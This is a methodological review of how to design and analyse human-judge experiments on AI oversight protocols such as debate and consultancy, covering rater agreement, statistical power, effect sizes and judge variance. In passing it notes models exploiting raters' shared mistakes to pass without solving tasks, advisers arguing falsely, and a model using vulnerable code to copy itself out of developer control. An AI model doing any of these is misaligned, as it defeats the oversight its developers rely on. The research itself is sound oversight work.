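This test covers only the overall error rate, but the paper's headline figure is the false positive rate. The false positive rate comes from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per task according to the sampling plan. If each answer had one independent judgement, the three increases would be 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors (calculated for this reference), which is hard to attribute to chance. However, judgements by the same person are not independent, and the paper does not repeat the judge-by-judge test for the false positive rate.

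The researchers could have made some analysis choices differently. Judges rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection. Part of the increase in false positives may therefore come from people who moved from unsure to mildly convinced. The researchers also began with a different selection of questions and reweighted the data to correct for this. They disclosed both choices, but readers cannot tell how much the results depend on them.

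The exclusions are easier to defend because the researchers made them during training, before the main results existed. They hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, removing those who did badly, especially those who accepted whatever the model argued. For the programming task they hired 20 and kept 10, mostly because the others had cheated or been careless. They also removed the people who were easiest to mislead, so ordinary raters might well do worse.

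### Agreement between raters is not accuracy

When researchers have no answer key, they often report how well raters agree. High agreement shows that raters apply a similar standard, but the standard may be wrong.

Suppose two people check 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Both reject the 10 wrong answers that contain obvious mistakes and approve everything else, including 20 wrong answers that are persuasive. They agree on all 100 answers, yet each is only 80% accurate and has approved two thirds of the wrong answers. Suppose two other people each make careless mistakes on 10% of answers, independently of each other. They agree on only about 82 answers, but each is 90% accurate.

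Adding raters would help the second pair, since a majority vote among three such people would be right about 97% of the time. A third person who found the same 20 answers persuasive would not improve the first pair's accuracy.

Wen and colleagues found signs that raters in their programming task shared mistakes. Different people's verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. Verdicts also correlated more strongly with the two-test reward, at 0.59, than with correctness. A developer who checked only agreement between raters would have had no warning that a model could pass the raters' tests without solving the problem. Similarly, Khan and colleagues selected judges who agreed with each other, which could not have removed an error that most of them shared.

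McAleese and colleagues studied ChatGPT answers that one contractor had called flawless. Without help, a second contractor rated such answers poorly only 6% of the time. When CriticGPT had reported a problem and a contractor checked its critique, the contractor found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a critique can also mislead its reader. Still, some of the answers that two unaided raters would have passed probably had serious flaws.

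Low agreement between raters is also informative, but it doesn't show who is right. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well simplified sentences from insurance contracts kept their legal meaning. Although the students had practised on 15 examples, received feedback and followed a detailed scoring procedure, they gave the same score only 26% of the time. Exact matches are a strict test on a ten-point scale, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was also only 0.10. Three students often gave full marks, while the other two more often gave the lowest score.

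The researchers averaged the five scores and used the averages to train an automatic measure of legal meaning. Averaging makes sense if the differences between scores are random, but here they seem to reflect two views of how strict to be, and the average may represent neither. A larger panel would make the average more stable but would not settle which view is correct.

Improving the instructions can also raise agreement without improving accuracy. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the parts of a scoring guide that caused the most disagreement among five model judges. On a set of news summaries, agreement (alpha) rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), but the judges' ratings came no closer to those of human experts. Human judges might respond differently, so a team that revises its instructions after a pilot should compare the new ratings with known answers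 as well as measure agreement.

### How small the typical rating study is

The four studies that collected human ratings differ in how they chose raters and how they treated multiple ratings from the same person. The numbers marked as estimates are this report's own calculations from the published margins, and they assume independent ratings.

| Study | Raters | Items | How the researchers chose raters | Allowance for repeated ratings by one person |
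|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | 19 thanked for the whole project | Roughly 80 to 100 planted flaws per condition (estimate) | OpenAI contractors fluent in English | None |
| McAleese and colleagues | Not stated | Equivalent to about 450 comparisons for the 62.8% result (estimate) | Contractors from the ChatGPT training pool | Not stated |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35, from 45 hired | 250 | Experienced readers from a freelance site, screened for accuracy | For error rate, not for false positives |
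| Wen and colleagues, programming | 10, from 20 hired | 250 | Mostly students with Python experience, screened for cheating and care | For error rate, not for false positives |
| Beauchemin and colleagues | 5 | 297 | Law students at one university | None, scores averaged |

Most rating studies in language research have been small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented in 2019 at EMNLP, a leading conference in the field. In each comparison, people rated outputs from a new system and the best existing one. They rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons, and the most common design had three people rate each item.

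Card and colleagues estimated from several large datasets how much raters and items vary, then simulated thousands of experiments to find out what such a design can detect. With three raters, 100 items and the amount of variation found in most of the datasets, a study had adequate power only if the true difference was at least a fifth of the rating scale. On a five-point scale that is 0.8 of a point (calculated for this reference), a very large gap between two competing systems. Even when raters and items varied little, a study of 100 items needed ten or more ratings per item to detect a difference of 0.2 of a point. These results depend on the datasets available, so they indicate the scale of the problem but do not replace a power calculation for a particular study.

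Treating ratings as evenly spaced numbers can further reduce a study's power. A rating scale gives an order, but the step from 1 to 2 need not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5, and averaging the scores assumes that it does. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) argued that human evaluations are even more underpowered than earlier work had suggested. Its simulations showed that a model that uses only the order of the ratings, and allows for differences between raters and items, is better at detecting small effects, especially when ratings vary a lot.

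In debate experiments, this problem affects confidence ratings and scores for how helpful an argument was, but not accuracy, because each judgement is either right or wrong. McAleese and colleagues avoided it in their main comparison by counting only which review scored higher, not by how much. Saunders and colleagues instead reported that the average rating of the model's summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when contractors saw critiques.

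Small samples are still common enough that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) cites both papers on statistical power to motivate a method that combines a few human ratings with many automatic scores.

### Attempts to repeat published evaluations

A study is hard to repeat if its procedure is unknown, however large its sample. Card and colleagues could not determine the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments in the papers they surveyed, or the total number of raters for 28%.

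The ReproHum project set out to have partner laboratories repeat a large number of published human evaluations from language research. Its organisers first had to find repeatable experiments. In 2023 Anya Belz, Craig Thomson, Ehud Reiter and Simon Mille estimated that only about 5% of human evaluations had enough public information and few enough practical obstacles to be repeated. They put the share at about 20% with help from the original researchers. The main problems were missing information, researchers who did not reply and flaws in the experiments themselves.

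*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* reports flaws in every experiment that passed this selection. Some of the original teams had loaded the wrong outputs for people to rate, while others had published numbers that did not match their data or excluded participants without a fixed rule. Repeating such an experiment exactly would reproduce the mistake, but a corrected version would no longer be a direct replication.

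The repeats that did go ahead had mixed results. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) repeated an evaluation of fact-checking explanations and supported the original conclusions. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a test of software that detects missing or added content in translations. The original study covered translation from English into Chinese and German, but the new team had skilled annotators only for German. The repeat broadly confirmed the original conclusions, although some results differed significantly, even with good documentation and the original code. Belz and colleagues surveyed repeated evaluations more widely and found worryingly low reproducibility, both in the scores and in the conclusions researchers drew from them. Their survey could include only evaluations that someone had managed to repeat, so it does not cover the large majority, which lack the information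 needed to repeat them.

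## Choosing the comparison and the effect size that would matter

The size of debate's benefit depends on the comparison. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were 88% accurate after debates, which was 28 percentage points higher than unaided judges and 10 points higher than judges in consultancy. It was 1 point lower than the 89% that readers with the full text had reached in earlier work on a wider set of similar questions.

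### The judge alone

Comparing a protocol with an unaided judge tests whether the protocol adds anything. This is an easy test to pass if judges cannot see the story they are asked about, because they can do little more than guess without help, and almost any genuine quotation will improve their answers. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the weak baseline problem. A judge who reads a debate gets more information as well as a different procedure, and there is no obvious way to separate their effects.

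A judge working alone is a harder baseline to beat when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On tasks with a hidden text, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than alone. On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

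Debate still beat consultancy on both kinds of task, so the same data could support an enthusiastic summary or a lukewarm one. Kenton and colleagues wrote that the evidence for debate would be strong if it made judges clearly more accurate than unaided judges and, ideally, as accurate as judges who have the text. In their tests, giving the judge the text always worked better than debate.

### A single adviser

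Comparing debate with consultancy tests whether an opponent protects the judge from an adviser who may be lying. The result depends heavily on how trusting the judge is. A judge who always agrees with the adviser is right 50% of the time in consultancy, because the adviser's assigned answer is right half the time. In open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, the same judge is right as often as the adviser, which for a good model may be over 90%.

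In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, sided with the consultant 72% of the time, even before they had trained the consultant to be persuasive. They retrained the judge on human judgements to remove this bias, since otherwise debate could have beaten consultancy merely because the judge was gullible.

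Kenton and colleagues described consultancy as a weak baseline for the same reason. Sudhir and colleagues went further and argued that beating it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They proposed to measure how much a protocol rewards an adviser for telling the truth. Let a be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an adviser has defended it, and b the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after an adviser has defended that one. Their measure, the agent score difference, is

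D = log(a) − log(b).

If a truthful adviser brings the judge to 0.8 confidence in its answer and a lying one to 0.6, D is about 0.29. A judge who believes every adviser completely has a = b = 1, so D is zero no matter how honest current models are. That judge would still look excellent if measured by ordinary accuracy in open consultancy.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small model as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as advisers. They used a version of D that avoids infinite values and simplifies to 2(a − b). Averaged over four variants of each protocol, debate scored 1.39 and consultancy 0.33, while the judge alone scored 1.24. Debate's advantage over consultancy was nearly seven times its advantage over the judge alone. The simplification, averages and ratio are this reference's own calculations.

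The criticism of consultancy as a benchmark is convincing, but the new measure, 2(a − b), ranks consultancy and debate in the same order as the average probability that judges give to the correct answer when the adviser is right half the time. The measure is a rescaling of that average (derived for this reference). It is more useful for detecting blind trust, but it requires models to lie convincingly on instruction, a limitation that Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge.

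Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use of AI, since the model gives its own answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recommended open consultancy as a baseline and said they knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy by a leading model.

Kenton and colleagues found that on hidden-text tasks, model judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate, where one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it. But when the chosen answer was wrong, judges noticed far more often in open debate.

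Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer is 70% accurate but never catches an error. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore used macro-F1, which averages separate scores for how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. A judge who accepts every answer would score about 0.41 out of 1 (calculated for this reference).

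On this measure, adding a critic to open consultancy raised scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no clear effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections.

There are two objections to using open consultancy as the only baseline. Sudhir and colleagues note that it reflects how current models behave, and while these usually argue for the truth, future models may not. In an online discussion, Akbir Khan objected that a non-expert can find a one-sided argument plausible whichever side it takes. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it, whereas a judge in a debate has to choose between them.

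### Both arguments without a debate

Debate differs from consultancy in two ways, because the judge hears both sides and the two sides can answer each other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects with two further comparisons, using 433 questions about stories that their model judge could not see:

| Protocol | What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
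| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches in separate sessions, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches, with the chance to reply | 77% |

Debate had a 9-point advantage over consultancy, and 7 of those points remained when no one could reply to anyone else. Even the other 2 points may not come from rebuttal, because the researchers had trained the debaters to win debates and the consultants to persuade without an opponent. Single-round debates, which allow no replies, were as accurate as two-round debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

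The original case for debate rested on refutation, so this comparison matters to anyone who wants to know why debate works. None of the three main experiments with human judges included it. The advantage of about 10 points they found for debate may come largely from hearing both sides, which a developer could provide more cheaply by asking a model for the best case for each answer.

### The model's own answer

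If a person with a model's help is less accurate than the model alone, the person has made the answers worse. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues found no sign that assisted people were more accurate than the model alone. A protocol in which assisted people don't beat the model may still be useful if it catches the few errors that matter, but a developer would need to show that it does.

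People who work with a model and beat both the model and their own unaided accuracy still may not have been overseeing it. Participants achieved this in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, and Recchia and colleagues reanalysed their conversations. On the general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6 on average), and accuracy was highest when they had sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not. Easier questions may also have needed less conversation. The pattern did not appear on the questions about long stories.

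Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives an accuracy of 70%. A model is right on 75% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses the model only for the other 60%, they reach 85%, which is better than either alone, without detecting any mistakes in the model's reasoning. If the model improves to 98%, the same strategy adds less than 1 percentage point to the model's own accuracy. A team can check whether this strategy explains a gain by measuring how often judges reject the model's wrong answers on questions they could not answer alone.

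### One difference on several scales

Even with the comparison fixed, the same result can look large or small. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. The following figures were calculated for this reference from those rounded percentages:

- The difference is 10 percentage points, or one more correct judgement in every ten.
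- The odds of a correct judgement, meaning right judgements divided by wrong ones, are 5.25 in debate and 2.85 in consultancy. The odds ratio is 1.84.
- Cohen's h, the difference between 2·arcsin(√accuracy) for the two groups, is 0.25.
- Errors fall from 26% to 16%, a reduction of 38%.
- The estimated ceiling was 92.5%, so debate closes 10 of the 18.5 points between consultancy and the ceiling, or 54%.

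These scales need not agree about which of two improvements is larger. The table compares the result with two invented ones.

| Accuracy | Points | Odds ratio | Cohen's h | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 74% to 84% | 10 | 1.84 | 0.25 | 38% |
| 94% to 97% | 3 | 2.06 | 0.15 | 50% |

Percentage points are the easiest to use in a decision because they translate into a number of wrong labels. They mislead when accuracy is already close to its maximum, where 3 points may be all that anyone could gain. The percentage reduction in errors works better in that case, but it exaggerates trivial changes, because going from two errors in 1,000 to one counts as a 50% reduction.

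Readers often misunderstand odds ratios. With an odds ratio of 1.84, judges were 84/74, or 1.14, times as likely to be right after a debate, not 1.84 times. Cohen's h helps with planning because differences with the same h take roughly the same number of judgements to detect, but it has no practical meaning of its own.

The share of the gap closed depends on the ceiling, which is an estimate. Michael and colleagues counted the 10% of answers that debaters rated completely ambiguous as half right. They noted that the true ceiling could be higher, because debaters can sometimes guess which answer the question writer intended. Debate closes 38% of the gap if the ceiling is 100%, and 67% if it is 89%, the accuracy of readers on the wider set of questions.

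The result is equally uncertain on any scale. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 points (calculated for this reference, assuming independent judgements), so debate may have closed almost none of the gap or all of it.

### Outcomes that use the judge's confidence

A judge who is 51% sure of the right answer and one who is 99% sure count the same toward accuracy. Two common scores instead use the probability p that the judge gave to the correct answer. The log score is log₂(p), so a judge who always says 50% gets −1. Michael and colleagues used this score with a penalty for extra rounds, which is left out here. The Brier score is (1 − p)², where lower is better, and the same judge gets 0.25.

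These scores can rank protocols differently from accuracy and from each other. In an invented example, judges using protocol A are right 80% of the time and always 99% sure, while judges using protocol B are right 70% of the time and always 70% sure.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B | Better protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | A |
| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.210 | A, slightly |
| Log score | −1.34 | −0.88 | B |

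Protocol B does better on the log score because the penalty for being 99% sure of a wrong answer is 6.6 points, whereas the Brier penalty can never exceed 1. Protocol A does worse than a coin flip on the log score.

Similarly, judges in the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues were usually right but scored worse than guessing. Their average score of −1.24 includes a penalty for extra rounds, but the penalty accounts for at most about 0.2, so they would have scored no better than guessing even without it (calculated for this reference). Judges of human debates were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

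A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of zero has a log score of minus infinity, so researchers have to limit extreme probabilities. Recchia and colleagues set the limits at 1% and 99%. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the penalty for a confident mistake would rise from 6.6 to 10 points, which could reverse the result of a small study. A team should therefore fix the limits before seeing the data.

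The choice of score depends on how the developer will use the judgements. If each judgement becomes a label of right or wrong, accuracy and the two error rates are enough. If the judge's confidence is used as the training reward, as Arnesen and colleagues did, a badly calibrated judge distorts the reward even when the verdict is correct.

### Setting the smallest effect of interest

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would change a decision. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists six ways researchers arrive at a sample size: measuring the whole population, using the resources available, aiming for a certain precision, calculating power, following a rule of thumb, or admitting they have no justification. The later textbook version calls an explicit smallest effect of interest the strongest basis. Because the true effect is unknown, a team that plans around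 the effect it expects cannot know its real chance of success, but if it plans around the smallest effect of interest, it knows how likely it is to miss an effect of that size.

Many teams instead copy the effect from a pilot or an earlier paper. Researchers tend to follow up encouraging results, which chance has often inflated. Suppose debate truly raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, and many teams each run a pilot with 50 independent judgements per protocol. About 27% of the pilots will show an advantage of 10 points or more, and the average advantage in those pilots will be about 15 points, three times the true value (calculated for this reference with a normal approximation). If only these teams continue, and they base their sample sizes on their pilots, their studies will be much too small. In an example from the textbook, using the published effect size gives a sample size of 17 participants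 per condition, while correcting it for publication bias gives 73.

Labels such as "small", "medium" and "large" are no better. By convention, a Cohen's h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 10-point difference between debate and consultancy therefore counts as small, although it removes more than a third of the errors. A medium effect would raise accuracy from 74% to 92% (calculated for this reference), close to the estimated ceiling. The textbook traces one popular rule of thumb to a misreading of the statistician Jacob Cohen. Later writers cited him as saying that typical effects in social science are medium, but he had written that many were likely to be small.

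The large number of labels developers collect is also not enough to show that every small effect matters. Primbs and colleagues (2022) warn against such blanket justifications in psychology and ask for evidence, or at least reasoning that could turn out to be wrong. For an experiment with human judges, that reasoning can start from costs.

### A worked example for training labels

Suppose a developer currently collects labels by having judges question a single adviser, which takes 20 minutes per label and gives 74% accuracy. Debate would take 30 minutes per label. With a fixed amount of judges' time, the developer must choose between more labels and more accurate ones.

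If the wrong labels are random, the useful signal in each label is roughly proportional to (2q − 1)², where q is accuracy. This is a standard approximation for learning from noisy labels. It gives zero for labels that are right half the time and 1 for perfect labels. The calculation, made for this reference, has three steps:

1. At 74% accuracy, each label carries (2 × 0.74 − 1)² = 0.230.
2. A debate label costs 1.5 times as much, so it must carry at least 1.5 × 0.230 = 0.346 to be worth the money.
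3. Solving (2q − 1)² = 0.346 gives q = 0.794, or 79.4% accuracy.

Debate needs an advantage of 5.4 points to make up for its extra time, so the developer could set the smallest effect of interest at about 5 points. This threshold depends strongly on how long a debate takes. It would be 2.8 points if a debate took 25 minutes and 9.9 points if it took 40, which even the advantage found by Michael and colleagues would barely exceed. Debates could also be quicker than consultancies, as they were in that experiment, and then the developer would want to know how much accuracy it could give up for the time saved.

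The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that errors are random. Extra labels cannot average out mistakes that judges share, and training can teach a model to exploit them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards flawed reasoning. A developer worried about this should define the smallest effect of interest in terms of the rate of accepted wrong answers. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut that rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points.

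Once a team has fixed the threshold, it can test whether the effect exceeds that threshold, instead of only whether it exceeds zero. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* calls this minimum-effect testing. An equivalence test uses the same threshold to check whether the effect is too small to matter.

### A threshold for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes one proposal in which debate supplies a trusted reward signal for training an honest system. The proposal also relies on assumptions about how training converges and about arguments too convoluted for the judge to follow.

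For this purpose, the remaining error rate matters much more than an advantage over consultancy. If the argument requires judges to accept no more than 1% of dangerous answers, reducing errors from 26% to 16% does not bring the system close to approval. The relevant threshold is an absolute error rate, measured with advisers who are trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

The questions used by Michael and colleagues could not test such a threshold, because measured accuracy had a ceiling of about 92.5% and a judge with a true error rate of 1% would look much worse. Rare failures can also disappear in an average. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst results, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

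## Calculating how many judges and questions are needed

Once a team has fixed its comparison and smallest effect of interest, it can calculate how many judgements to collect. The simplest calculation treats every judgement as independent. In real experiments, one judge answers several questions and several judges answer the same question, so the result is usually a minimum. Figures below without a named source were calculated for this reference using the normal approximation.

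### Independent judgements

To detect a difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level, each protocol needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements. The expression p(1 − p) is the variance of one judgement that counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The 7.85 is the square of about 2.8, because a study has 80% power when the true effect lies 2.8 standard errors from zero, as Gelman and Carlin explain in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). Of those 2.8 standard errors, an estimate needs 1.96 to be significant, and the other 0.84 leaves enough margin for four in five estimates to get that far.

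For the accuracies that Michael and colleagues found, 84% in human debate and 74% in human consultancy, the calculation has three steps:

1. The two variances are 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134 and 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, which add up to 0.327.
2. Multiplying by 7.85 gives 2.565.
3. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.10² = 0.01, gives 256.5, so each protocol needs 257 judgements.

If the difference is half as large, 84% against 79%, each protocol needs 943 judgements. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample, because the formula squares the difference. Detecting the 5.4-point threshold from the training-label example, a rise from 74% to 79.4%, takes 959 judgements per protocol. A team that wants 90% power replaces 7.85 with 10.5, which raises the first two sample sizes to 344 and 1,263.

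The 2023 team estimated that each human debate took two person-hours, so 943 debates would take about 1,900 hours, not counting consultancies. This is the main practical argument for using language models as the advisers, since only the judge's time then limits the sample.

### The power of the 2023 experiment

For the 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, the standard error of the difference is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/154 + p₂(1 − p₂)/96, or 5.4 points. A true difference of 10 points is 1.86 standard errors from zero, so the experiment had about 46% power to detect it. Splitting the same 250 sessions evenly would have raised this to 50%. If the true difference was 5 points, the power was about 17%.

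The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, although the standard test gave a p-value of 0.043. The results differ because the standard test calculates the standard error from one pooled accuracy for both groups, while the interval uses each group's own accuracy. With separate accuracies, the test gives p = 0.051.

The number of debates is also slightly uncertain, because an appendix table in the paper by Michael and colleagues lists 155 human debates, not 154. If the judge got the extra debate wrong, the standard test gives p = 0.056. None of this changes the estimate of about 10 points, but it makes the label "significant" a poor guide to how much the experiment established.

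### Why significant estimates are too large

The lower a study's power, the more its significant estimates overstate the true effect. Suppose the true difference is 5 points and the groups have 154 and 96 judgements. The standard error is 5.1 points, so an estimate must reach 10 points to be significant. Across many such experiments, the significant estimates would average 12.7 points in size, about 2.5 times the true difference.

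This multiple is the exaggeration ratio, which Gelman and Carlin define as the expected size of a significant estimate, ignoring its sign, divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The table gives both measures for groups of 154 and 96, with accuracy in debate held at 84%.

| True difference | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
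|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 46% | 10.5 points | 1.5 | Under 0.1% |
| 8 points | 33% | 10.3 points | 1.7 | Under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 17% | 10.0 points | 2.5 | 1% |
| 3 points | 9% | 9.8 points | 4.0 | 6% |

At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%. By that standard, the 2023 experiment gives good evidence about the direction of the difference but poor evidence about its size.

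The sample size a study needs depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people, which reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if the true difference had been a full point, a statistically significant result from a sample of that size would have had the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstated the difference eightfold on average.

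These calculations require a true effect size, and a study's own estimate is the wrong source for it because the resulting power only restates the p-value. If an estimate has a p-value of exactly 0.05 and the true effect equals the estimate, half of all repeats will fail to reach significance, so the calculated power is always about 50%. Gelman and Carlin recommend using evidence from outside the study. For debate, the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues suggest differences of about 10 and 8 points, though chance may have inflated those too.

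Gelman and Carlin also object to planning around the smallest effect that would matter, because the true effect may be smaller. That effect is still the right basis for the sample size, as the previous section advised, because a developer who would ignore a 3-point gain loses little if the study misses one. If the study finds a significant difference, the developer should also calculate how exaggerated that difference would be if the true gain were 3 points, and should not use the raw estimate in a cost calculation.

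### How many significant findings would be true

The chance that a significant finding is true depends on the p-value, the study's power and the share of tested ideas that are correct. Suppose teams test 1,000 oversight protocols, of which 100 improve accuracy by 10 points and 900 have no effect. With 46% power, 46 of the useful protocols produce a significant result, and so do 45 (5%) of the useless ones. Only about half of the 91 significant findings are therefore true.

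In general, if π is the share of tested protocols that work, the share of significant findings that are true is

π × power / [π × power + 0.05 × (1 − π)].

| Power | 10% of tested protocols work | 50% of tested protocols work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 94% |
| 46% | 51% | 90% |
| 17% | 27% | 77% |

π matters more than whether power is 46% or 80%, and no experiment measures it. Debate had a theoretical argument in its favour, which most untested ideas lack, but the two earlier experiments led by Alicia Parrish had found no benefit. A reader who set π at 10% should give the 2023 finding roughly even odds of being true, while one who set it at 50% should be fairly confident in it. A second significant result from an independent study with the same power would raise the more sceptical reader's estimate to about 90%.

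The formula's simplifications can make its figures too low or too high. It counts significant results that favour either protocol, but a false positive is as likely to favour consultancy as debate. Among results that favour debate, the sceptical reader's 51% rises to 67%. Flexible analysis, however, can push the rate of false positives well above 5%, which lowers every figure in the table. The formula also divides protocols into those that work and those that do nothing, although few changes to a procedure have an effect of exactly zero. For that reason Gelman and Carlin prefer to ask how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign and how far it is from the true effect.

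### Several judgements from one judge

Some people are better judges than others, so judgements by the same person tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in judgements that comes from differences between judges. It is 0 if all judges are equally good and 1 if each judge is either always right or always wrong. If a judge makes m judgements, each with variance σ², the variance of that judge's average is

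(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is called the design effect. A team that has calculated a sample size for independent judgements multiplies it by this number. With ten judgements per judge and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the team needs 489 judgements per protocol instead of 257.

Each additional judgement from the same judge adds less information. A group of k judges cannot supply more information than k/ρ independent judgements, however many they give. At ρ = 0.1, the limit for 26 judges is 260 independent judgements. The formula assumes that every judge gives the same number of judgements. If a few people do much of the judging, the design effect is larger, because the result depends more on how good those few are.

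All this applies when each judge uses only one protocol. The calculation changes if every judge uses both, as Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. They split each response into an overall average, the effect of the condition, the participant's general level, the participant's departure from the average effect, and chance. When the same people take part in both conditions, their general level raises or lowers both averages equally and drops out of the difference, so one protocol can no longer look better because it happened to get better judges.

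Far fewer judges are needed if each one uses both protocols. With ρ = 0.1 and ten judgements per judge, detecting a difference between 84% and 74% accuracy takes 98 judges if each uses only one protocol. It takes 52 if each gives five judgements under debate and five under consultancy, provided debate helps every judge equally.

Debate may help some judges more than others, and this variation does not cancel out when the same judges serve in both protocols. A sample that happens to include people who benefit unusually strongly from debate will still overstate its value. To measure how much the benefit varies, a team needs several judgements from each judge under each protocol. Judd and colleagues note that with only one judgement from each judge under each protocol, a team cannot tell this variation apart from chance.

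Their models also assume that one response does not affect the next. A judge who has seen several debates may question a consultant more sharply, so a team should randomise the order of the protocols for each judge. The 2023 experiment could not do this because it introduced consultancy months after the debates began.

The model that Michael and colleagues fitted to check their result gives some idea of how much judges differ. The estimated variance in general skill is 0.2 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct judgement), and skill specific to human consultancy adds 0.3. If ρ is approximated as the log-odds variance times p(1 − p), it is about 0.03 in human debates and 0.10 in human consultancies. Many of the same people judged both, so differences in general skill largely cancel when the two are compared. This may be why allowing for judges moved the p-value only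 slightly, to 0.0487.

In consultancies with GPT-4, the additional variance was 2.8, far larger than in any other setting. Some judges were apparently much better than others at dealing with a model that argued badly, so the 80% accuracy in that setting depends heavily on who the judges were. All these variances are rough estimates because the whole project had only 19 people, and a team that uses them for planning should also try values two or three times as large.

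### Questions are a sample too

Researchers want to know whether debate helps on questions like the ones they used, not only on those exact questions. The questions are therefore a sample, like the judges, and an effect that holds across many judges may not hold on other questions. Judd and colleagues describe the same problem in memory research. An experimenter tests many people on one list of words, averages each person's score and analyses the averages. This tests whether the result would hold for other people, but not for other words. Ignoring the fact that the words are also a sample produces far too many false positives, and Judd and colleagues think that this causes many failures to replicate.

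For a design in which every judge and every question appears equally often under both protocols, the squared standard error of the difference is approximately

SE² = τ_J²/J + τ_Q²/Q + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n.

Here J is the number of judges, Q the number of questions and n the number of judgements per protocol. The standard deviation of debate's benefit is τ_J across judges and τ_Q across questions. The formula is a simplified form derived for this reference, and it slightly overstates the error because the last term already includes a little of the other two.

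Recruiting more judges shrinks the first and last terms but leaves τ_Q²/Q unchanged. Power therefore rises towards a ceiling that depends on the number of questions, and this ceiling may be low. In the table, each judge answers 20 questions, half under each protocol, and the benefit of debate has a standard deviation of 10 points across both judges and questions. Both standard deviations are assumptions, because nobody has published good estimates for debate.

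| Judges | Questions | Total judgements | Power for 84% against 74% | Power for 84% against 79% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 50% | 17% |
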